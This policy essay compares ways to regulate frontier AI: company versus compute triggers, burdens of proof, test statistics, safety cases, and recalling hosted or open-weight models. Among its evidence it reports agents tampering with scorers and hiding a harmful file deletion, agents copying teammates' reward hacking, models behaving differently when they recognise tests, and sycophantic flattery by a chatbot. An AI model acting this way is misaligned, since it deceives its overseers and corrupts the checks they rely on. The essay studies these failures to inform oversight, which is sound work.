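One advantage of a company-based rule is that companies change more slowly than models. Officials who aren't engineers can follow which firms spend billions on AI more easily than they can follow training techniques. The law also wouldn't need to define what counts as a new model. Under a model-based rule, a regulator has to decide whether a retrained chatbot with a friendlier tone is new. A covered company would instead report at regular intervals on the abilities and tests of every model it was training, storing or selling. It would also report between those dates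 if it made a decision likely to bring a big jump in ability.

Their strongest argument concerns risks that don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might quietly abolish an internal check on management. It might also have one model that works well as an independent agent but knows little biology, and a weaker model that knows a great deal of it. Both models could pass their tests and still be dangerous when used together. The July break-ins, which began with a wrongly connected test network, fit this argument well.

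Banks and insurers are already subject to this kind of law. A bank can make a safe account risky overnight by managing its money badly, whereas a drug company can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. Regulators therefore watch the bank itself. Examiners in the US normally do a full review of each bank every year, or every 18 months for smaller banks. They rate the bank from one to five on six points, including capital, loans and management, and can require it to fix a weakness before it has lost any money.

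Regulators can also restrict a company's whole business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, from growing until it improved its controls. To impose the cap, which lasted until 2025, the Fed didn't have to show that any particular loan was unsafe. Some of the 2026 proposals to limit how fast an AI company's models improve would work similarly.

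State insurance regulators decide many of their responses in advance. They compare each insurer's capital with a benchmark calculated from its risks. An insurer that falls below twice the benchmark must submit a recovery plan, and one that falls below 70 percent of it normally comes under the regulator's control.

Examiners would look at how an AI developer protects its weights, vets its staff, monitors the agents it uses internally and decides what to release. The law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, from publishing information to supervision as close as a nuclear plant's, without choosing between them. The insurance ladder would be hard to copy because AI companies have nothing comparable to capital, a single number that falls as the danger grows. Supervisors might use results from surprise drills, such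 as how long a company takes to notice an agent outside its test environment, but they would have to learn what counts as a good result.

Most current proposals combine a model line with a company line.

| Rule | Training compute | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, extra duties for systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | None |
| California (SB 53) and New York (RAISE), main duties | 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
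| FRONTIER Act, framework and audit | 10^26 FLOP | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, independent verifier | 10^26 FLOP | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
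| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | None | More than $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

#### Objections to a company trigger

A company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries so that none reached the threshold. Courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic, and California and the FRONTIER Act count affiliates together. An attempt would also be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier.

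Timing is a more serious problem, because the figures the law uses can lag behind a company's growth. Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, but under the Federal Reserve's rules it wouldn't have faced a stress test until 2024, and it failed in 2023. A new AI laboratory that raised $3 billion and trained a frontier model before selling anything would have no revenue, so it would escape the main duties in California and the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers. An earlier draft of the federal bill would have exempted it from the lightest tier too, since even ordinary frontier developers needed more than $50 million in revenue to be covered, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The July bill dropped that floor. Ball and Ramakrishnan's text handles this case better than the others, since it counts planned spending and ignores revenue.

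Critics can also say that a budget doesn't show how dangerous a model is. A company could waste a billion dollars on a poor model, while a cheap one could explain how to make a pathogen. CSIS notes that Governor Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might become "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones it covered. Lawmakers accepted part of this argument in its replacement, SB 53, which includes a finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law.

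Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law often relies on imperfect proxies, and that the rules' main job for now is to help the government learn about new risks, which the biggest spenders are most likely to encounter first. They accept that supervising a few companies won't be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They suggest protecting infrastructure against attack and, if a manageable number of smaller firms held the dangerous systems, writing separate rules for them.

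This reply works if a dangerous ability appears at the richest companies well before anywhere else, because supervisors could use the interval to find out what to test for. The interval is short if a rival can distil the leading model within months, and there may be none for a specialised biology model that never needed a large budget.

### Four cases

Four invented products show how much depends on the choice of trigger.

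- A leading hosted chatbot has 100 million subscribers who pay $20 a month. Its developer used 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train the model and spends $10 billion a year on AI research.
- The same developer distils the small model described earlier, with a total of about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and sells access to it to 50,000 businesses, including 15,000 in the EU. It keeps much of the larger model's knowledge of biology.
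- A smaller laboratory publishes the weights of a frontier model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory has $300 million a year in revenue and spends $700 million on AI research.
- A start-up with $30 million in revenue runs a companion app for two million people, many of them teenagers. It pays for access to the leading chatbot's model and has adjusted the model's personality with a little fine-tuning.

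| Trigger | Hosted chatbot | Distilled model | Open-weight model | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to consumers | Yes | No, only businesses buy it | Doubtful | Yes |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes | No, only the model underneath |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | No | No, only the model underneath |
| Dangerous ability in biology tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only the model underneath |
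| 10,000 business users in the EU | Yes | Yes | Nobody knows | No |
| One million users of any kind | Yes | Nobody knows | Nobody knows | Yes |
| Company spends $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's combined trigger | Yes | Partly, in the company's risk reports | No | No |
| California's main duties | Yes | Probably not | No | No |

The companion app could do a lot of diffuse harm, but it meets only two triggers, sale to consumers and total users. In the EU, the start-up that makes it also wouldn't become responsible for the underlying model, because the Commission says that normally happens only if a firm's changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The start-up would therefore have few of the duties designed for frontier developers. The chatbot's developer would have those duties, but it may know little about how the start-up's character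 talks to a lonely 14-year-old.

Sale to consumers therefore looks like the right trigger for basic duties on diffuse harm, with stricter duties for companies that have more users. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes this approach to online platforms, placing some duties on all of them and adding stricter ones for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A user threshold alone would exempt an app with 50,000 users, even if five of them were seriously harmed.

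A law meant to address everyday injuries can leave out the people it is meant to help if it applies only to frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary of its liability bill, gives both a child's suicide and a terrorist's biological weapon as reasons to act, but says the bill covers only frontier models trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the child had used a companion app that ran on a smaller model, the family would gain nothing from the bill.

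For the concentrated hazard, test results are the best guide in the table because they identify all three models that could help an attacker. Each of the simpler triggers misses at least one. The company threshold catches the distilled model but misses the open-weight one, which it would have caught if a giant such as Meta or Alibaba had published it. The EU's compute threshold catches the open-weight model but misses the distilled one.

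Applying the rules when either the company line or the EU line is crossed would cover all three. Anthropic and California require both a large model and a large company, so their tests miss the open-weight model, even though it crosses Anthropic's compute line. California chose its revenue line for reasons unrelated to how dangerous a model is. Legislators first set it at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to a 2025 California Assembly analysis, and a later Assembly analysis (2025) lists the increase to $500 million among changes made to answer opponents.

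Using either line alone would bring in more small laboratories, many with harmless models. A law could limit their costs by requiring only that they let a government office or an approved evaluator test each model before release for a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Heavier duties would follow only if the model failed. Companies would also have less incentive to avoid looking for dangers, because any company above the line would have to take the tests whatever results it expected. Large developers would still need supervision as companies, since a test before release comes too late to prevent an accident during training.

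Even this arrangement would miss a distilled model from a small rival. Suppose a start-up collects millions of the leading chatbot's answers and uses them to train its own model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The start-up is below the company line, and its model is below both compute lines. If it publishes the weights, government testers can download the model, and the EU can designate it. California legislators removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass any change.

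## Who must prove what, and whether it can be proved

Once a rule covers a model, someone must still show that the model is dangerous or that it isn't. Lawmakers can copy the wording of three American regimes. The CPSC must find an unreasonable risk of injury before it imposes a standard, a reactor applicant must give the NRC reasonable assurance of adequate protection, and a drug company must give the FDA substantial evidence that its drug works.

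### What the phrases demand

The drug standard is the most exact. It requires substantial evidence, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies, and the FDA has traditionally expected two successful trials. Under the usual statistical test, a drug that does nothing has about a one-in-40 chance of looking effective in one trial and a one-in-1,600 chance in both of two trials. The nuclear standard is reasonable assurance, which the NRC has declined to equate with 95 percent confidence or any other percentage. It leaves its experts to judge each case.

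For household goods, the government has to prove that a product is dangerous. Courts will uphold a CPSC safety rule only if substantial evidence supports the agency's findings. In 1982 the agency banned a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. A federal appeals court overturned the ban the next year, partly because the agency had based a precise estimate of cancer risk on one experiment with 240 rats. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen in 2004, though that didn't settle how dangerous the foam had been at the levels found in homes. If the foam had been a medicine that needed approval, its maker would have had to prove it was safe, and the same experiment would probably have kept it off the market.

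The EU's new liability directive falls between these positions, because its presumptions can pass the burden to the company partway through a lawsuit.

The drug standard would be hard to apply to AI. Drug trials measure a benefit that should appear in many patients, while AI safety tests check for something that should never happen. The best possible result of a safety test is that nothing happened, and people can disagree about how much that proves.

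### When the burden should shift

A regulator can make two mistakes, which are to release a dangerous model and to hold back a safe one. Let p be the chance, on the evidence so far, that the model is dangerous. Let L be the average loss if a dangerous model goes out, and D the loss from holding back a safe one. Releasing the model then costs p × L on average, and holding it back costs (1 − p) × D. The regulator should hold the model back when

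p > D / (D + L)

In the table, D is a three-month delay that costs the public $2 billion. All the amounts are invented.

| Danger | L, the loss if a dangerous model goes out | Hold the model back if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drug advice, until the company fixes it | $50 million | 98 percent |
| Help for criminals who break into company networks | $20 billion | 9 percent |
| Help in starting an epidemic | $2 trillion | 0.1 percent |

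Suppose the regulator concludes from the evidence that there is a 2 percent chance the model is dangerous. In the first case, the expected loss is $1 million from release and nearly $2 billion from delay, so the model should go on sale. In the last case, the expected loss from release is $40 billion, so it shouldn't. But if the government had to show that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous, it couldn't block release in either case. At 2 percent, the expected losses from release and delay are equal when L is 49 times D, or $98 billion. If the possible loss is larger than that, the model should stay off the market until the developer can reduce the 2 percent chance of danger.

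A legislature could instead keep the burden of proof on the government but require it to prove only a smaller chance of danger. That standard would be easier to meet, but the developer has the model, the logs and the engineers, so it can usually get the evidence more cheaply than an agency can. The developer also has little reason to look for evidence of danger if a lack of it keeps the model on sale.

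The formula's weak point is p, the probability of harm, which is largely a guess for an event that has never happened. Two sensible officials who put it at 0.01 percent and 1 percent would reach opposite decisions about the epidemic. The formula also gives absurd results if L, the size of the loss, grows without limit. No developer could prove that the chance of disaster was below one in a billion, so the rule would forbid every new model, including those that might help defend against the same disaster.

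### Ten thousand clean answers

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 10,000 questions and finds no dangerous answer. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the chatbot fails on a fraction f of questions, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − f)^n, or about e^(−fn), which drops to 5 percent when fn is about 3. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean answers, that limit is three in 10,000, so a chatbot that answers a billion questions could still fail up to about 300,000 times.

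For everyday injuries, a limit like that can be good enough. The chatbot that gives warfarin patients a dangerous answer once in 500 conversations does so to about 200 people a year, and some of them are harmed. A standard could require the company to show that the rate is below one in 10,000, which would mean at most about ten dangerous answers a year. Showing this takes 30,000 test answers with no dangerous ones among them. A model can produce that many in an afternoon, though somebody has to grade them. After release, logged conversations keep increasing n.

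Rare catastrophes are harder to rule out by testing. Showing that a model would help start an epidemic less than once in a billion conversations would take three billion trials without a failure, and the testers would have to recognise any failure that occurred. Aircraft makers face a similar problem, because a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of flying. They solve it by measuring how often each part fails and using those rates to calculate the risk for the whole aircraft, but a neural network doesn't have parts with known failure rates.

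The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which is often false for AI models. If the 10,000 answers come from 100 questions asked 100 times each, and the model always fails the same questions, the test amounts to only 100 trials and the limit is 3 percent. Real use also includes attackers, who keep rewording a question until something works instead of picking questions at random.

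A developer could also report only its good results. If a model fails on average three of every 10,000 questions, a developer that runs 20 separate batches of 10,000 has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one batch with no failures to show the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators seldom face this problem, because companies must register a drug before trying it on people, and outside scientists often help to design the trials. An AI company can run a test without anyone outside the company knowing.

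The calculation is least reliable when a model notices that it is being tested. If a model recognises 99 tests in 100 and behaves well on those, only 100 of the 10,000 trials measure its ordinary behaviour, and the limit is again 3 percent. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no limit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses such awareness as a problem for fixed tests, which is why the company also monitors its models during training and use and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

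### What regulators could learn from three recent tests

#### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan, a security start-up, began publishing safety results for many companies' models on 1 December. One test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

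OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. These results could be very useful to a product regulator. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is too large for a margin of error to explain, and the lower rate is evidence that a safer design is feasible, which a jury or an agency wants to know when judging an alleged defect.

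The finer rankings are less certain. The 95 percent range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the test probably can't separate it from Gemini 4 Neon. The rates may also be too low, because they count only detected cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and avoids this problem by planting loopholes whose use a program can detect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used an AI monitor to find cheating in its own cyber tests this summer, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

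An agent that appears safe when tested alone may not be safe in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent copied it, and 34 percent cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Licensing tests of single agents would have missed that kind of danger.

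#### Right once, or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests something closer to the warfarin problem. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times running, which means 16 correct answers in a row. By that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 percent.

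Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on 16 tries in a row. Some of that gap comes from Opus refusing to answer harmless questions. Those refusals are annoying but not dangerous, so a regulator would want to count them separately.

GPT-6.2 Astra also mostly failed the same few questions every time. It scored 97.8 percent on single tries and 92.4 percent when it had to be right 16 times in a row, where random errors would have given about 70 percent. This helps a product regulator, because a fault that repeats is easier to find and fix, but an inspector will find it only by happening on the right wording.

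A regulator could conclude from this that a single headline score is poor evidence of reliability, and that any standard should require repeated answers to reworded questions. The results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes about images, so they are of little use for judging drug advice. The exam wasn't designed to detect dangerous abilities.

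#### Breaking into a defended network

AISI tested for a dangerous ability with its Zero Energy range, a simulated company network with strong defences that took the institute five months to build. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

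A small sample is enough here to show that the model has the ability. Even one success would have done so, and 12 successes in 12 runs show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model succeeds at least 78 percent of the time in that setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence, since better tools or instructions might have changed the result. Tests of ability can therefore support a finding that a model is dangerous much more easily than a finding that it is safe. The tests also go out of date quickly. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to hold for much longer.

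The result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do, because AISI had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse, no defenders were responding to the attacks, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A regulator could reasonably rule that GPT-6.2 Astra needs strong safeguards before release, and would then have to ask whether its safeguards are strong enough.

Gray Swan's tests offer a partial answer for a different danger, biological weapons. Its testers got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in 2.9 percent of their attempts to trick the model into helping with such weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within 24 tries. A company that hosts its model can close the attacker's account long before that, and one successful trick doesn't produce a working weapon. But a 2.9 percent failure rate, which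 would be good for a product, is worrying for a safeguard that people deliberately try to defeat.

### Making the developer argue

No single test could prove enough to justify a licence, so several regulators of hazardous industries accept a safety case, which is an argument supported by evidence. The operator starts with a claim, such as that a model won't cause a catastrophe when staff use it inside the company, then divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The evidence can include facts that testing the model wouldn't reveal, such as how the company isolates its test network. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, following a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people.

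The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The chapter makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe, hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Other claims concern the monitoring and barriers that would limit the damage if the company were wrong. The chapter also lists limitations, including the possibility that models notice tests more often than the company believes.

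The claim about hidden misalignment shows how such an argument works and how it can fail. It rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training actually used, and direct tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic judges that each one alone makes the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Suppose the problem were real and each line of evidence still had a one-in-three chance of looking just as reassuring. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them looking reassuring would be one in 81. But if any model that could hide the problem from one could hide it from all four, the chance would be one in three.

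Anthropic also claims that its list of threats is sufficient. This may be the hardest part of any safety case to support, but a regulator can help by having outsiders draw up their own list before they read the developer's.

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. An official review concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. In the reviewer's opinion, a competent safety case would have found the dangers that destroyed the aircraft.

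Outside reviewers can challenge a safety case only as far as their access allows. The nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's chapter in October. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It didn't, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. A reviewer with such limited access can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but not whether the evidence is right. Later reviewers should have better access, now that Anthropic has let evaluators in.

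### Could a developer meet a licence standard today?

In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that companies should release frontier models only when the government can assure the public that the models are aligned and safe. They describe a system in which the developer makes its safety case before development begins. With no model yet to test, the case would have to rest on earlier models and on the barriers around the new one. They think American courts would probably allow such a system but worry that agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

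Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, doubts that the tools for such a decision exist. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reviews a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June. Khan argues that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves, and that the plan leaves a government office to develop the methods later with the companies it will be measuring. The plan would require that office to test models before release, but the office couldn't block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. A model could therefore go on sale while the evidence was still unclear, as an ordinary consumer product can.

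Khan's objection is strongest for loss of control. For hacking, AISI has since shown that a government laboratory can measure a dangerous ability convincingly, though measuring the safeguards is harder. A developer could probably prove much about its own precautions today. It could have outsiders try to steal the weights, show that its test network has no route to the internet, and demonstrate how quickly staff notice and stop an agent that gets out. A licence that required only those things would be demanding but attainable.

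No developer could yet meet a licence requirement to prove that the model itself will behave well. Nobody can yet show that a model able to break into a defended network won't do so on its own initiative, because it may act differently under test and because agents copy one another's cheating. Mark and Scher's rule and the NRC's standard would therefore both stop such a model, while Amodei's plan would let it go ahead unless the government objected.

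## Whether a released model can be taken back

A government that allows a model's release on incomplete evidence is relying on being able to reverse that decision later. Product-safety law also relies on recalls for household goods, but these often fail, since a recall probably misses most of the items already in people's homes. Whether an AI model can be recalled depends mainly on who holds its weights.

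### From a patch to deletion

The EU's AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Commission can order the recall of a general-purpose model, but the Act doesn't define recall for models. A developer can take at least six measures, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | What the developer does | Whom it reaches if the model is hosted | Whom it reaches if the weights are public |
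|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Retrains the model to correct a fault | Everyone | People who download the new version |
| Filter | Adds a separate program that blocks some requests or answers | Everyone | People who choose to run it |
| Rollback | Returns to an older version | Everyone, if the older version still runs | People who prefer the older version |
| Limited access | Serves only approved customers | Everyone else, who lose the model | New downloaders, if every site carrying the file cooperates |
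| Shutdown | Turns the model off | Everyone | Nobody with a copy |
| Deletion | Destroys its copies of the weights | Everyone, permanently | Nobody with a copy |

A developer can quickly roll back a model it hosts. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. OpenAI started returning everyone to the previous version on 28 April and finished in about a day. A developer can also bring back a model that has been completely withdrawn. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that Fable, which went off the market in June 2026, was available again by 2 July.

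Deletion is irreversible. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, has ordered it several times. In 2021, for example, it made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. But after an accident, deletion would also destroy the best evidence, because investigators would want to run the model to see what it did. Shutting the model down protects users just as well. The main safety reason to delete it instead is that someone might steal the weights.

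A hosted model can also be hard to take back completely. Many businesses that use an API choose a dated version of a model so that their software keeps behaving the same way, and the developer has to fix or retire each of those versions too. A rival may also have trained a model on the hosted one's answers. In The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accuses the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of doing this with Fable to improve its Kimi K3 model. If that is true, taking Fable off the market did not remove what Kimi K3 had learned from it.

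### Copies nobody can call back

Once the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party shows how hard it would be to remove such a model even from companies that wanted to cooperate. The committees looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all of which use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, adaptable and good.

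The committees' precedent is telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about it in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The last of that money came only in December 2024. A model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast, because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that another company buys without learning where the model came from.

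Estimates of how long removal would take differ. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the warning that it could take several years and cost billions of dollars. In their foreword, the committees' chairmen use those figures for the pattern that Huawei set, but say that replacing products derived from an AI model "can take months of work". Both could be right, since a firm that knows which models it runs might replace them in months, while finding them all across the economy could take years. The committees therefore want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product, which would help locate models for removal roughly as a customer list helps a toaster maker carry out a recall.

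Even a perfect list would affect only people who obey the law. The committees mostly worry about ordinary firms relying on Chinese technology, and those firms would probably switch if Congress told them to. An attacker wouldn't switch, and can remove a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

A large model's size makes a recall slightly easier to enforce. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and holding them in memory at one byte each takes at least 35 Nvidia H100 chips, or about $70 an hour at a rental price of $2 per chip. Cloud companies could refuse to run a recalled model, though they can't easily see what their customers run. These obstacles might stop a casual user but not a criminal gang with stolen money, and the smaller models that developers distil from large ones need far less hardware.

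### What Moonshot took out first

Since a developer can't fix downloaded copies, it has to do most of its safety work before publishing. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The model's hacking ability rose as Moonshot trained it on more tasks, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

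Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released one on 81.0 percent. Kimi K3 had managed 33 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

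The removal doubled the model's failure rate, but it would hinder an attacker less than that increase suggests. If successes were independent, an attacker with three flaws to choose from would exploit at least one 99.3 percent of the time with the released model and 99.9 percent with the unfiltered one. Both figures would be lower for real attackers, who rarely get a hint or the source code, but the gap might well stay small. Hacking ability seems to come from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep.

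Filtering may work better when the danger comes from particular facts. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about biological threats from a small model's training data. The model then withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than it takes to undo a model's trained refusals. It could still use dangerous information that an attacker supplied, for example with a search tool.

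Moonshot defends the release by saying that it doesn't want open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than hosted models that have been public for at least three months. The principle is reasonable as far as it goes, but an attacker may still prefer a weaker model whose use nobody monitors.

The order of the release is also worth copying. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company offered the model through its own apps and API first and promised the weights by 4 November, so for about 11 days it could still have decided not to release them. Publishing weights is almost impossible to reverse, so the International Center for Law & Economics' option-value argument for delaying rules also supports a much longer hosted period before the weights are released. That period wouldn't reveal every risk, because someone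 planning an attack could wait for the download.

### Stolen models

A stolen hosted model is beyond its developer's control, like a published one, but it could be more dangerous because the developer probably never removed dangerous material from its training data. The developer may not know about the theft. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service, the copy may stay secret, so software companies won't know which flaws to repair first.

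The closest thing to a public test came in late February 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. About a week later, someone posted them on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded and shared them. LLaMA was too weak to be very dangerous. If a stronger model leaked, police could seize the copies they found, but they could not know whether they had found them all.

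Prevention is the only dependable remedy, and it has to start before release because the weights exist from the start of training. Anthropic's proposal would require the largest developers to protect the whole development environment against insiders and outsiders, and to hire people to try to break in. The developers would also have to report to the government the kinds of weaknesses these people find and the progress made in fixing them.

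### What withdrawal costs and what it can't undo

The longer a model stays on sale, the more it costs to withdraw. Holding back a new model leaves people with the old one, but by the time a regulator wants to withdraw a model, firms may have built hospital software or call centres around it. Before release, the regulator should hold back the hypothetical model that might help criminals break into company networks if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 9 percent. If a shutdown a year later would cost $6 billion, three times as much as the delay before release, the threshold rises to 23 percent. At a 15 percent chance of danger, the regulator should therefore stop the model before release but not withdraw it a year later.

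Rolling back to an older version is much less disruptive than a shutdown, provided the developer has kept that version running and customers' software still works with it. A law could require developers to keep the previous version running and compatible for a few months after each release.

People can also depend on a model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and its other older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Character Technologies was more careful that autumn when it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It first spent several weeks reducing the time they were allowed. An emergency order would probably not allow such a transition.

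Businesses benefit from a model that nobody can take away. By late July, Microsoft (2026) and dozens of other companies had signed a letter arguing that open weights give Americans greater control over the technology they rely on. Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the signatories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A clinic with a downloaded model can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, triples its prices or receives a government order. People who want a recall power worry that users could keep running a model despite such an order.

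A recall also changes only what a model does afterward. If a chatbot has already given someone a workable weapon design, fixing the chatbot doesn't remove the design from that person's computer. The developer of a hosted model can at least search its logs, find the account and call the police. The House Homeland Security Committee says an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks around the start of October 2026, reportedly using an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek couldn't cut off the attacker because it had no account to close. After a data breach, customers can change their passwords but not their medical histories. A released pathogen is the worst case because it copies itself and can evolve to evade treatments.

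### Checking before release

The formula for holding a model back can take recall into account. Let r be the share of the loss that a recall could still prevent. A dangerous release then costs (1 − r) × L instead of L, and the regulator should hold the model back when

p > D / (D + (1 − r) × L)

Take the $20 billion hacking danger and the $2 billion delay, and suppose that recalling a hosted model would prevent 90 percent of the loss. The regulator should then stop the release only if it thinks the model is more than 50 percent likely to be dangerous. If the weights are public and a recall prevents nothing, that threshold is 9 percent. If the model is hosted but there is a one-in-ten chance that someone steals it before the recall, the threshold is about 34 percent. So a regulator should need less evidence of danger to stop a release when its power to recall the model is weaker.

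Even if a recall were 90 percent effective, the threshold for requiring a check before release would be only a 1 percent chance of an epidemic that could cause $2 trillion in losses. The 90 percent figure is far too optimistic, because nobody would know to recall the model until people were falling ill. A check before release therefore makes sense for this risk even when the model is hosted.

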